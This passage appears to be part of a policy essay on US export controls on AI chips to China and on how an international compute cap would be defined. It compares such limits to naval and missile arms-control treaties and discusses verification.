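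In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 "and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips", and began reviewing applications case by case. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, a rival chip already on sale, has a TPP of 20,919 according to National Law Review, 0.4 percent below the limit. BIS probably set the TPP limit to fit an existing chip, as the SALT II negotiators set theirs to fit the SS-19.

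The rule also limits quantity. Under the licence conditions printed in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Chinese demand for the H200 was again weak, at least at first, partly because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had earned nothing yet from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports.

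### Did the limits lead to smuggling, or help Huawei?

Some critics say that the 2023 rule replaced lawful redesign with smuggling. Others, above all Nvidia, say that tight limits help Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative. Both claims depend on how much computing power each source of chips supplied. The table uses imprecise public estimates. It treats every smuggled chip as an H100 and every Huawei chip as an Ascend 910C, which has a reported TPP of about 12,480 and a memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s.

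| Source | Chips | Total TPP | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s sold in China in 2024 (SemiAnalysis forecast) | 1,000,000 | 2.4 billion | 4.0 million TB/s |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 (central estimate of the Center for a New American Security) | 140,000 | 2.2 billion | 0.5 million TB/s |
| Huawei's maximum output in 2025 (US Commerce Department official) | 200,000 | 2.5 billion | 0.6 million TB/s |

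Smuggling did not simply replace redesign after the 2023 rule. Nvidia kept redesigning chips after the rule and sold about a million of one of them. Smuggling also began before the rule. In June 2023, when the A800 and H800 were still legal to sell to China, Reuters described dealers in Shenzhen selling small numbers of A100s and H100s.

The narrower claim that the rule made smuggling more profitable is more convincing. Before the rule, a Chinese company could lawfully buy an H800 with the same TPP as an H100. Afterwards the best lawful chip had about a seventh as much, so an H100 became much more valuable to anyone who wanted to train a large model. On these estimates, smugglers supplied nearly as much TPP as the H20 did, but only about an eighth of the memory bandwidth, so the H20 and the smuggled chips served partly different needs. The smuggling figure could be far off, though, since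 the Center for a New American Security gave a range from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

The April 2025 restriction provides another test, because for a few months China could not legally buy the H20 either. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in the following three months. That is less than 25% of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in a single quarter. Many of the smuggled chips were B200s, a newer generation that these buyers might have wanted even if the H20 had been available.

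Nvidia argues that Chinese customers who can't buy American chips will buy Huawei's instead. It says those sales will fund Huawei's next chip, and programmers will learn to write software for Huawei's chips rather than Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent.

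In the short run this seems weak, because Huawei's problem was supply. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 advanced chips that year. If so, it could sell all of them with or without competition from the H20. Those chips would have matched a million H20s in TPP but provided only about a sixth of the memory bandwidth. Kessler was defending the controls, however, so his estimate may have been low, and Huawei has a strong reason to expand production.

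Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, because guaranteed customers make it easier to build factories and software. But the events of 2025 and 2026 partly count against it. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, Beijing steered buyers away, so the looser limit did not win the market back. Nvidia could answer that the controls had taught Beijing not to rely on American chips, and nobody can know what would have happened without them. Nvidia also loses billions of dollars from tight limits, so its forecasts deserve some skepticism.

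### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review describes demand rising in China's neighbours as it fell in China. The October 2023 rule required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going, but did not specify whether renting counted.

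BIS tried to limit computing power worldwide in January 2025 with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. About a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement on Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, but it did not ask data centres to stop using chips they already had.

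BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on renting chips, was filed on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will give companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes the exporter knows that it will provide such access.

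Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or, by National Law Review's count, 334 of the newer B200s. Whether 758 H100s exceed that threshold depends on how the TPP of each chip is rounded, since they total 11,994,592 at 15,824 each and 12,000,656 at 15,832 each. The abandoned 2025 rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

BIS anticipated several ways around the threshold. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two sites, because the total covers all data centres that share their work as one system. Nor can it switch customers without permission once the chips arrive, because a later change of use also needs authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Systems that recommend products or content are exempt, but only if they are "exclusively designed and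 exclusively used" for that, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A system that also writes text, for example, loses the exemption, whereas a shell with a second purpose fell outside the Hague Declaration.

Chips installed in the United States are not exports, as National Law Review points out, so the rule still does not limit how much computing power a Chinese company can rent from an American data centre.

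BIS also claimed that the 2023 rule had always covered renting when a Chinese company used more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. BIS's claim about the 2023 rule is hard to accept because, according to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress never passed. As with the American statement on heavy missiles in 1972, the other side never agreed to this reading, but BIS can penalise companies that ignore it unless a court decides otherwise.

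The percentage would also be a poor limit by itself. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in a centre of 100,000 uses only 10 percent of the centre, but has 13 times the computing power the new rule allows without a licence.

The rule also deals with Chinese firms that design their own chips and have foreign factories make them. A factory can't easily tell how fast a customer's finished chip will be, and the designer may lie about it. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced chips are covered data-centre chips unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), designers from China and several other countries can no longer rebut this presumption unless BIS has approved or authorised them.

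The 2023 thresholds for individual chips are unchanged, so the H20 is still below them. Lawyers' summaries leave it unclear whether chips below those thresholds count toward the 12 million aggregate. National Law Review describes the aggregate as the sum across "all the chips in a group", while WilmerHale refers to the "advanced chips and listed equipment" in it. Suppose a data centre gives a Chinese customer 700 H100s and 1,000 H20s. If every chip counts, the total is 13.4 million and the exporter needs a licence for further advanced chips. If only listed chips count, the total is 11.1 million and the exporter doesn't need one.

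Earlier rules differ on whether to count chips below the main control line. A 2025 programme for approved data centres counted only chips at or above it, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints US trade regulations. But under the licence application instructions on the same site, applicants add up the TPP of "each integrated circuit" in the export. The narrower count fits a rule about advanced chips somewhat better, though a cautious supplier would count everything. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the threshold and the method of adding up key issues for industry comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

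Counting every chip would still not account for memory bandwidth. A customer could rent 757 H200s, with about 3,600 TB/s of memory bandwidth in total, without passing 12 million TPP. Under the same limit, it could instead rent 5,067 H20s with about 20,300 TB/s, enough to generate answers more than five times as fast.

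## How would a treaty define a cap on compute, and what would chip designers do?

The United States and China have not agreed on a cap on computing power. In autumn 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting SI incidents. The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The different names do little harm in a dialogue, but a treaty would need one definition of whatever it limits.

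On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The Chinese account is more general. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed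 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could accommodate. Even an incident channel needs a definition, because the two governments would have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

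For now, detailed caps on compute exist only in researchers' proposals.

### A line at sixteen H100s

The most detailed draft treaty appears to be the one in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until people know how to control it. They describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

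The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve any run above 10²². For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³. Parties could still own "covered chip clusters", but would have to keep them in declared facilities open to inspection. A cluster is covered if its computing capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s (a TPP of 253,184) or if its memory exceeds theirs (1,280 GB).

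The limit on hardware helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so nobody could quickly carry out a banned run on unmonitored chips.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second (Gbit/s), or if they work together over a network. The 25 Gbit/s figure was chosen because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The definition also covers any hardware that could do AI work effectively, whatever its maker designed it for. This closes the gap that Nvidia used with the RTX 4090D, but it may also cover people it was meant to exclude. Forty-eight RTX 4090 gaming cards, each with a TPP of 5,285, would reach the threshold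 for a covered cluster, so a large gaming café could count as one.

Other proposals and rules count different quantities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a standard of extra scrutiny for very large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) discusses a cap on the hardware that each actor may own. The table converts each threshold or cap into H100s at peak 16-bit speed. For limits on training, it gives the number of H100s that would reach the limit in 90 days.

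| Source of the line | Quantity | Line | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, clusters | TPP or memory | 253,184 or 1,280 GB | 16 |
| Scher and colleagues, training | Total operations | 10²² for approval, 10²⁴ for the ban | 1.3 and 130 |
| *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* | Operations per second | 5,000 trillion | 5 |
| US executive order (revoked) | Operations per second and network speed | 10²⁰ and 100 Gbit/s | 101,000 |
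| EU AI Act | Total operations in training | 10²⁵ | 1,300 |
| Belfield | Total operations in training | 10²⁶ | 13,000 |

Only the ban at 10²⁴ and the limit of 5,000 trillion operations a second are caps. The other thresholds determine who has to report, accept scrutiny or admit inspectors.

A limit on operations per second needs to specify a number format. A limit of 5,000 trillion would allow five H100s at their 16-bit speed but only two at their 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. TPP avoids this problem by multiplying speed by bit length. This is a good reason to start from the American definition of controlled chips, which uses TPP. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests starting there but does not propose copying the exact thresholds.

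Counting chips would be simpler still. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would start by giving each advanced chip an identity number in a registry. The agreement would control who may import chips without capping their number, but a government could use the same registry for a cap. Chip makers would then build larger chips, much as the limit on launchers in SALT I made it worthwhile to put more warheads on each missile. The processor in Nvidia's GB200 system has about two and a half times the TPP of an H100 and would still count as one chip, although it consists of two large pieces of silicon and could arguably count as two. Nvidia named one rack NVL72 after its 72 processors, then in 2025 announced a successor with 72 processors as NVL144, counting the two pieces of silicon in each.

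### The H20 under both tests

The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the American threshold of 2023, shows why the draft limits memory as well as TPP. Each H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so 106 of them total 251,008 and stay under the TPP limit. But each has 96 GB of memory, against the H100's 80 GB. Thirteen H20s have 1,248 GB, and a fourteenth would put the cluster over the memory limit of 1,280 GB.

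| Cluster | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 253,184 | 1,280 GB | 54 TB/s |
| 106 H20s (most allowed by TPP) | 251,008 | 10,176 GB | 424 TB/s |
| 13 H20s (most allowed by memory) | 30,784 | 1,248 GB | 52 TB/s |

Without the memory test, an unmonitored site could have the computing power of 16 H100s but about eight times their memory. Scher and colleagues say they added the test to prevent illicit training spread over many sites, each too small to be covered. In such training, each site typically holds a full copy of the model, trains it for a while on its own data, and then exchanges updates with the others. Each site's memory therefore limits the size of the model. As a rough rule, training takes up to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself, the latest correction to it, and two running averages. At that rate, the 1,280 GB in 16 H100s is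 enough for a model of 80 billion parameters, and 10,176 GB is enough for about 640 billion.

The memory test also catches groups of chips that can run models quickly, although the draft focuses on training and says that controls on running models would need more invasive measures. When memory is the bottleneck, 106 H20s could write answers almost eight times as fast as 16 H100s. This matters for training too, because in reinforcement learning a model writes many answers and learns from their scores. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but it doesn't specify whether the operations used to write those answers count toward the limit.

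The test is strict, since thirteen H20s have only 12 percent of the permitted TPP, but that seems reasonable if the aim is to keep large models out of unmonitored sites. The draft allows about 5 GB of memory for every 1,000 TPP, so a designer would next build a chip with that ratio, which uses both allowances fully. The H100 has exactly this ratio because the draft uses that chip as its unit.

### What designers could still improve

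The draft limits the size of a cluster's memory but not its speed. Memory in AI chips comes in stacks. A stack's bandwidth depends mainly on its connection to the processor, while its capacity grows with the number of layers. Designers could therefore get more bandwidth from the same 80 GB by using more, shorter stacks. The chips would write answers faster, but the results of both tests would stay the same.

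Designers could also move memory off the accelerator. In the GB200, two accelerators share a central processor with up to 480 GB of its own memory, which they can read over a fast link. This memory is slower than the accelerators' own but useful for storing parts of long conversations. The draft does not define "accelerator memory", so an owner could argue that the 480 GB doesn't count, much as navies argued that protective water wasn't part of a ship's standard displacement.

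Faster links between chips also add capability, up to a point. The invented training step from the comparison of the H100 and the H800 has 80 milliseconds of arithmetic and 20 of waiting for the links. Links twice as fast would shorten the step from 100 milliseconds to 90. Even infinitely fast links would shorten it only to 80, so the gain in output can't exceed a quarter. Fast links are more valuable when the chips are weak, because more chips have to share the work. The H20 kept the H100's links, so 106 H20s have 6.6 times the total link speed of 16 H100s.

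The 25 Gbit/s test helps decide which chips belong to the same cluster, but it does not limit the links inside one. Sending 16-bit updates for a model of 70 billion parameters over such a connection takes about 45 seconds, which is far too slow to do after every 100-millisecond step. If the sites exchange updates once an hour, the transfer takes only 1.25 percent of the time. Researchers have trained smaller models with such infrequent exchanges, usually with some loss of efficiency or quality. The rule that chips "networked to perform workloads together" form one cluster would still cover these sites, but it depends on what the owners do with their chips rather than on the connection itself.

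Low-precision number formats probably offer designers the most under a cap on TPP alone. TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training of its V3 model with little apparent loss of quality. For that kind of work, an H100 does twice as much in 8-bit as in 16-bit at the same TPP. A chip built for 4-bit arithmetic could perform 3,956 trillion operations a second with the H100's TPP, four times the H100's 16-bit speed. Many trained models run well in 4 bits and would benefit from that speed. Training in 4 bits is harder because rounding errors accumulate, so the gain there is less certain.

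Scher and colleagues close this gap for total training operations but not for clusters. They count operations either in the format used or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation uses as much of the 10²⁴ allowance as a 16-bit one. But the cluster limit is measured in TPP, and 16 H100s working in 8 bits would reach 10²⁴ operations in one year, instead of the two years needed in 16 bits.

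The draft's TPP formula also doesn't specify which number format to use when a chip's TPP differs between formats. A chip that performs 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but only 250 trillion 16-bit ones has a TPP of 16,000 by the first measure and 4,000 by the second. Its owner could keep four times as many chips by choosing the lower figure. The US export rule avoids this by using the highest figure. If the draft did the same, it would need a slightly higher threshold, because rounding in Nvidia's published speeds would put 16 H100s just over the current one.

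At present, skipping zeros, or sparsity, mostly raises a chip's speed on paper. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a result, so Nvidia's recent chips can skip these operations if two of every four numbers are zero, which doubles the peak speed on the data sheet. To use this feature, a developer has to force half of a model's numbers to zero and then usually retrain the model to recover the lost quality. Developers of large models seldom seem to do this.

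Nvidia advertised the GB200's processor at 20,000 trillion operations a second, a figure that assumes 4-bit numbers and includes operations skipped because they involve zeros. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, it performs 2,500 trillion. A treaty that relied on advertised speeds could therefore overstate a chip's speed by a factor of eight. The draft sensibly counts only non-sparse operations, but this gives designers a reason to make sparsity work, since any speed gained from it is not counted. If they found a reliable way to train models with half the numbers set to zero, 16 H100s could do the work of 32 and stay under the limit.

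Dividing a processor into four smaller ones would not get around the cap under this draft, which adds up the TPP of every chip in the cluster. A maker could instead slow a chip through its firmware, the software built into it, so a treaty would have to count the hardware's full speed unless the restriction were permanent.

Few proposals deal with these features. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Five would restrict bandwidth or latency (the delay on a connection), but only two would restrict a chip's speed or number precision, and Scher is the lead author of both. The comparison has no category for a chip's memory size.

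The most important omission from a hardware definition may be the training method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. That 27-fold gain is much more than designers are likely to get from sparsity or faster links in the same period, which is why the draft also restricts research into better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives some support to that choice. It estimates how much computing earlier innovations needed and concludes that caps alone would be unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. It also finds that doubling the effective cap would make relatively little difference. So if a cap is meant to slow research, a twofold gain from clever chip design may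 not matter much. It matters more for the size of the models that an unmonitored site can train or run.

### Why rivals would choose different metrics

Negotiators would also know which chips each side makes when they chose a metric. The table compares two systems that Scher and colleagues name as examples of covered clusters, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. The Huawei figures are outside estimates. The last column shows how much TPP China would have for every 100 units in the United States if both countries received the same total allowance in the given metric and used it on these systems.

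| Metric for the cap | NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | China's arithmetic (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | 72 | 384 | 31 |
| TPP | 2.9 million | 4.8 million | 100 |
| Memory | 13.4 TB | 49 TB | 45 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,230 TB/s | 78 |
| Electric power | about 145 kW | about 560 kW | 43 |

Huawei cannot use the most advanced chip factories, so it makes up for weaker processors with more of them, more memory and more electricity. China would therefore have reason to prefer a cap on TPP to one on chips, memory or power. The United States would have reason to object to a cap on TPP alone, because under an equal TPP cap China would have more than twice the memory and about 28 percent more memory bandwidth. These are inferences from the hardware, since the two governments have not negotiated over a metric.

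The 16-H100 line would also treat the two designs differently. A site could keep six of the GB200's processors under either the TPP test or the memory test, which would use 95 percent of the permitted TPP. By TPP alone, it could keep 20 Ascend 910Cs, but the memory test would limit it to 10, which would use 49 percent. The memory test is meant to stop illicit training, but a Chinese negotiator could fairly complain that it halves what a site with Chinese chips may have.

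The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, which favours China. Nvidia's chips perform 8-bit floating-point operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while Huawei's 910C reportedly does not support 8-bit floating point. Under the draft, American developers using 8-bit would reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations sooner but could not do more operations. If 8-bit operations counted as half, they could do twice as many. Huawei has announced 8-bit floating point for its next chips, and China's preference might change once it has them.

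China might also argue that peak speed overstates what its chips do in practice, because Nvidia's software is more mature. The Americans had a similar motive in 1922, when they asked to leave fuel out of a ship's tonnage. A cap on measured performance would correct for the difference in software, but owners could make their chips run slowly during the test, just as a missile can be tested at less than its full range.

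## How far does the comparison between weapons and AI chips hold?

The comparison is strongest on how designers respond to a numerical limit and weakest on how long that limit stays useful. Chips also differ from ships and missiles in how well less powerful units work together and in what outsiders can learn about them.

### Design time

USS *Pensacola* entered service in February 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty and a little over five years after Congress authorised the ship. Soviet engineers began developing the SS-19 missile in about 1970, and it entered service in 1974. Nvidia took about a month to offer a chip that complied with the October 2022 export rule.

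That month is misleading, because Nvidia only altered a finished chip, as it did again to make the H20. A completely new accelerator usually takes two to four years, not much less than the SS-19 took. Warships could not be altered as quickly. Getting *Gorizia* down to 10,000 tons would have meant rebuilding the ship, and even the *Mogami* class, which was designed to take new turrets, spent months in the dockyard having them fitted.

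Chips also go out of date much sooner. The 1930 London treaty let a navy replace a new cruiser only after 20 years, while large cloud companies write off their AI servers over about five or six. Nvidia has released a new generation roughly every two years, so a treaty that lasted as long as the Washington treaty would span about seven generations of chips. A designer who misjudges the limit can correct the mistake in the next generation, long before negotiators meet again.

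### Joining weaker chips

Weaker weapons can also work together to some extent. In December 1939 three British and New Zealand cruisers, two of them with only 6-inch guns, drove *Admiral Graf Spee*, a sister ship of *Deutschland*, into Montevideo, and its captain later scuttled it. But two cruisers cannot combine their armour, and two shells do little to a plate that neither can penetrate. Missiles combine even less well. Two missiles with a range of 150 km cannot reach a target 300 km away, and two warheads that each have a 30 percent chance of destroying a silo have a 51 percent chance together, provided that the first explosion doesn't wreck the second warhead.

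Chips add up much better than weapons, because programmers can divide the arithmetic of training among thousands of them. Meta reported in 2024 that it trained its largest Llama 3 model at 43 percent of the chips' peak speed on 8,192 H100s and at 41 percent on 16,384. Doubling the number of chips therefore gave roughly 1.9 times the output, though the training setups differed slightly. Both setups used less than half of the peak speed, but even a single chip loses much of its speed waiting for its own memory.

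Weaker chips lose more than those strong ones. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. Suppose that 1,000 H100s spend 80 milliseconds of each training step on arithmetic and 20 waiting for their links, and that 6,700 H20s wait twice as long because more chips must exchange results. The step then takes 120 milliseconds instead of 100, and the buyer needs about a third more H20s to get back to 100. Electricity is a larger burden. An H20 is rated at 400 watts and an H100 at 700, so the H20s draw almost four times as much power for the same peak arithmetic.

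A limit on each chip therefore mainly raises the cost of computing power. A limit on each cruiser did more, because building more thinly armoured ships did not give a navy one that could survive 8-inch shells. But the same difference helps a cap on total compute. The London negotiators had to invent an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers, whereas adding up the TPP of different chips causes much less distortion, at least for training.

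### Who designs, and who writes the rule

The Italian naval command decided to build overweight cruisers, and Soviet design bureaus worked for the Soviet state. Nvidia, by contrast, is a company that wants to sell chips, and its H20 customers were in China, the country the rule was meant to restrain. The closest precedent among weapons is probably the Iskander-E, whose makers also designed it to fit an export limit.

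Companies have less reason than navies to break a limit secretly. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications because buyers want them, and the US government can prosecute it for publishing false ones. Commercial pressure therefore leads companies to redesign their chips lawfully, and smugglers commit most of the violations. A treaty would change these incentives, because Nvidia and Huawei would each design for customers at home, and a government that wanted more computing power could quietly tolerate a loophole that its own company had found.

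Governments also control AI companies less closely than they controlled arsenals. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with company heads' control over when to release a powerful model. A state that signed a compute cap would first have to impose it on companies that had not negotiated it.

A government can revise its export rules on its own, but the parties to a treaty must agree on every change. The table compares how long four gaps stayed open.

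| Gap | Opened | Closed | Time | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers of up to 10,000 tons | February 1922 | April 1930 | 8 years | The treaty's parties |
| No definition of a heavy missile | May 1972 | June 1979 | 7 years | Both superpowers |
| Fast chips with slow links | October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 months | The US government |
| Memory bandwidth of the H20 | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months | The US government |

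The United States closed the gaps in its chip export rules about six times as fast. It also did so on its own terms, whereas in 1979 it had to accept the SS-19 itself as the dividing line. But a government that can tighten a rule alone can loosen it just as easily, and the United States reversed its restriction on the H20 after three months. The rules put no obligations on China, which was free to build up Huawei. The speed of the American revisions is therefore weak evidence of how a treaty would cope with the same designs.

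### What a fixed line is worth

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb. That amount stays roughly constant because it depends on physics, but the computation needed for a given AI result falls as algorithms improve.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of twice as much computing in less than eight months, and 243 times as much over five years, the planned life of SALT I. Welding and lighter machinery helped naval designers put more armour on 10,000 tons, but a new cruiser could not do the work of hundreds of old ones.

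Missiles are a closer comparison, because better guidance made warheads more effective, somewhat as better algorithms do for chips. Against a hardened silo, halving a warhead's miss distance has about the same effect as making it eight times as powerful. By public estimates, the typical miss of American ICBMs fell from about 2 km in the early 1960s to about 100 metres in the mid-1980s. That twentyfold gain was equivalent to an 8,000-fold increase in explosive power over some 24 years, or about 45 percent a year. The estimate for algorithms is 200 percent a year. It is uncertain and depends on the task, but even a much lower figure would exceed the rate for any weapon in these cases.

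How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. The Washington powers wanted a ratio between their fleets, and progress that all sides share doesn't change a ratio. A compute cap meant to keep the United States and China level could work the same way, unless one of them kept a better algorithm secret. A cap meant to prevent anyone from building a particular kind of AI would fail unless the parties kept lowering it.

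### What outsiders can see

The British Admiralty told the cabinet in 1932 that nobody needed inspections to learn how many ships a navy had or how large their guns were. It admitted that espionage would miss small excesses in tonnage, but expected that "large excess would be readily detected". Coe and Vaynman cite this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) to explain why the naval treaties worked without inspectors. Warships took years to build, mostly in the open, so a rival had time to notice and respond.

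The Admiralty was a little too confident. The excess weight that Italy hid in the *Zara* class was enough to match the weight of its armour. Japan later built *Yamato* behind screens, and the Americans did not learn the true size of its 18.1-inch guns until around the end of the war. Japan had left the treaties by then and no longer had to declare its ships, but the example still counts against the view that a battleship could not be hidden.

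Outsiders know different things about chips, as the table shows.

| | How many there are | What each one can do | What it is being used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Visible in yards and ports | Guns are visible; weight is hard to judge | Movements are partly visible |
| Missile silo | Visible to satellites | Analysts estimate the missile from its test flights | Targets are secret |
| AI chip | Hidden inside buildings | Data sheets give the figures, and a buyer can test them | Hidden without records from the operator |

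Rivals could easily count cruisers and missiles but were unsure of their quality, whereas chips on the open market are generally easier to examine than to count. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. American analysts in the 1970s could not buy a Soviet SS-19 missile to examine. Because both sides could measure the same chip, a treaty's technical definitions would be easier to apply than SALT II's five percent rule. If a government kept a military chip off the market, however, its rivals would have to guess at its quality as well as its number.

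Counting AI chips is much harder. An analyst can find a large data centre from its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but its electricity use gives only a rough idea of what is inside. Based on the figures for the two systems compared earlier, 50 megawatts would run about 1 billion TPP of Nvidia's GB200 systems but only about 430 million TPP of Huawei's CloudMatrix. The building might also contain only ordinary servers. A cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which the Scher draft's rules start to apply, needs about 20 kilowatts and fits in an office building.

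In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the sixteenth century. They rated each on how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and economies use it. Long-range missiles are easy to distinguish and have few uses, which made agreements easier. Warships are also easy to distinguish, but maritime technology is so widely used that inspectors in a shipyard could learn much that was unrelated to the treaty. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where agreements almost always failed. They put AI there and advise states to restrict behaviour instead of capabilities.

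Their reasoning fits AI software better than chips. They describe military purposes hidden in source code, whereas a compute cap applies to every large cluster, so inspectors do not need to tell military from civilian work. That removes part of the detection problem. But the cap would also restrict hospitals, banks and search engines, and inspectors would still have to enter data centres where many kinds of work share the same machines.

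### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman explain why a state might refuse to admit inspectors even when it intends to comply. Monitoring has to show that the state is keeping its promise, but it can also reveal where its forces are weak. If reassuring the other side takes more access than the state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one.

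They set this out in a model of two states, in which one might arm and the other watches. In the simplest kind of agreement there are no inspections, and the watching state relies on its own intelligence. The agreement can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that intelligence catches it before it succeeds. S is the two sides' combined saving from avoiding an arms race or a war, G is the cheater's gain from succeeding, k is the cost of the programme for one period, and δ, which is below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the cheater's expected loss from being found out, and the right side is its expected gain.

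To see why building time matters, take invented values of S = 4, G = 12, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.95.

| Chance that the programme succeeds in one period | Detection needed for the agreement to hold |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% | No level is enough |

A battleship belongs near the top of the table, because a navy needed years to complete one. Existing chips are nearer the bottom, since a company could move them into an undeclared building in weeks. They would still need to run for months to produce an important model, and the Scher draft relies on this delay when it leaves only small, slow clusters unmonitored. Larger stocks would need much better detection, which probably means access to the data centres.

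Coe and Vaynman's main historical example is Iraq between the Gulf War and 2003. By their account, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections even after suspending his weapons programmes, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question staff from the office that ran his personal security. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces for fear of exposing its own weaknesses, and France would not accept limits without inspections. Vaynman adds in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible, so the trade-off is not the only factor.

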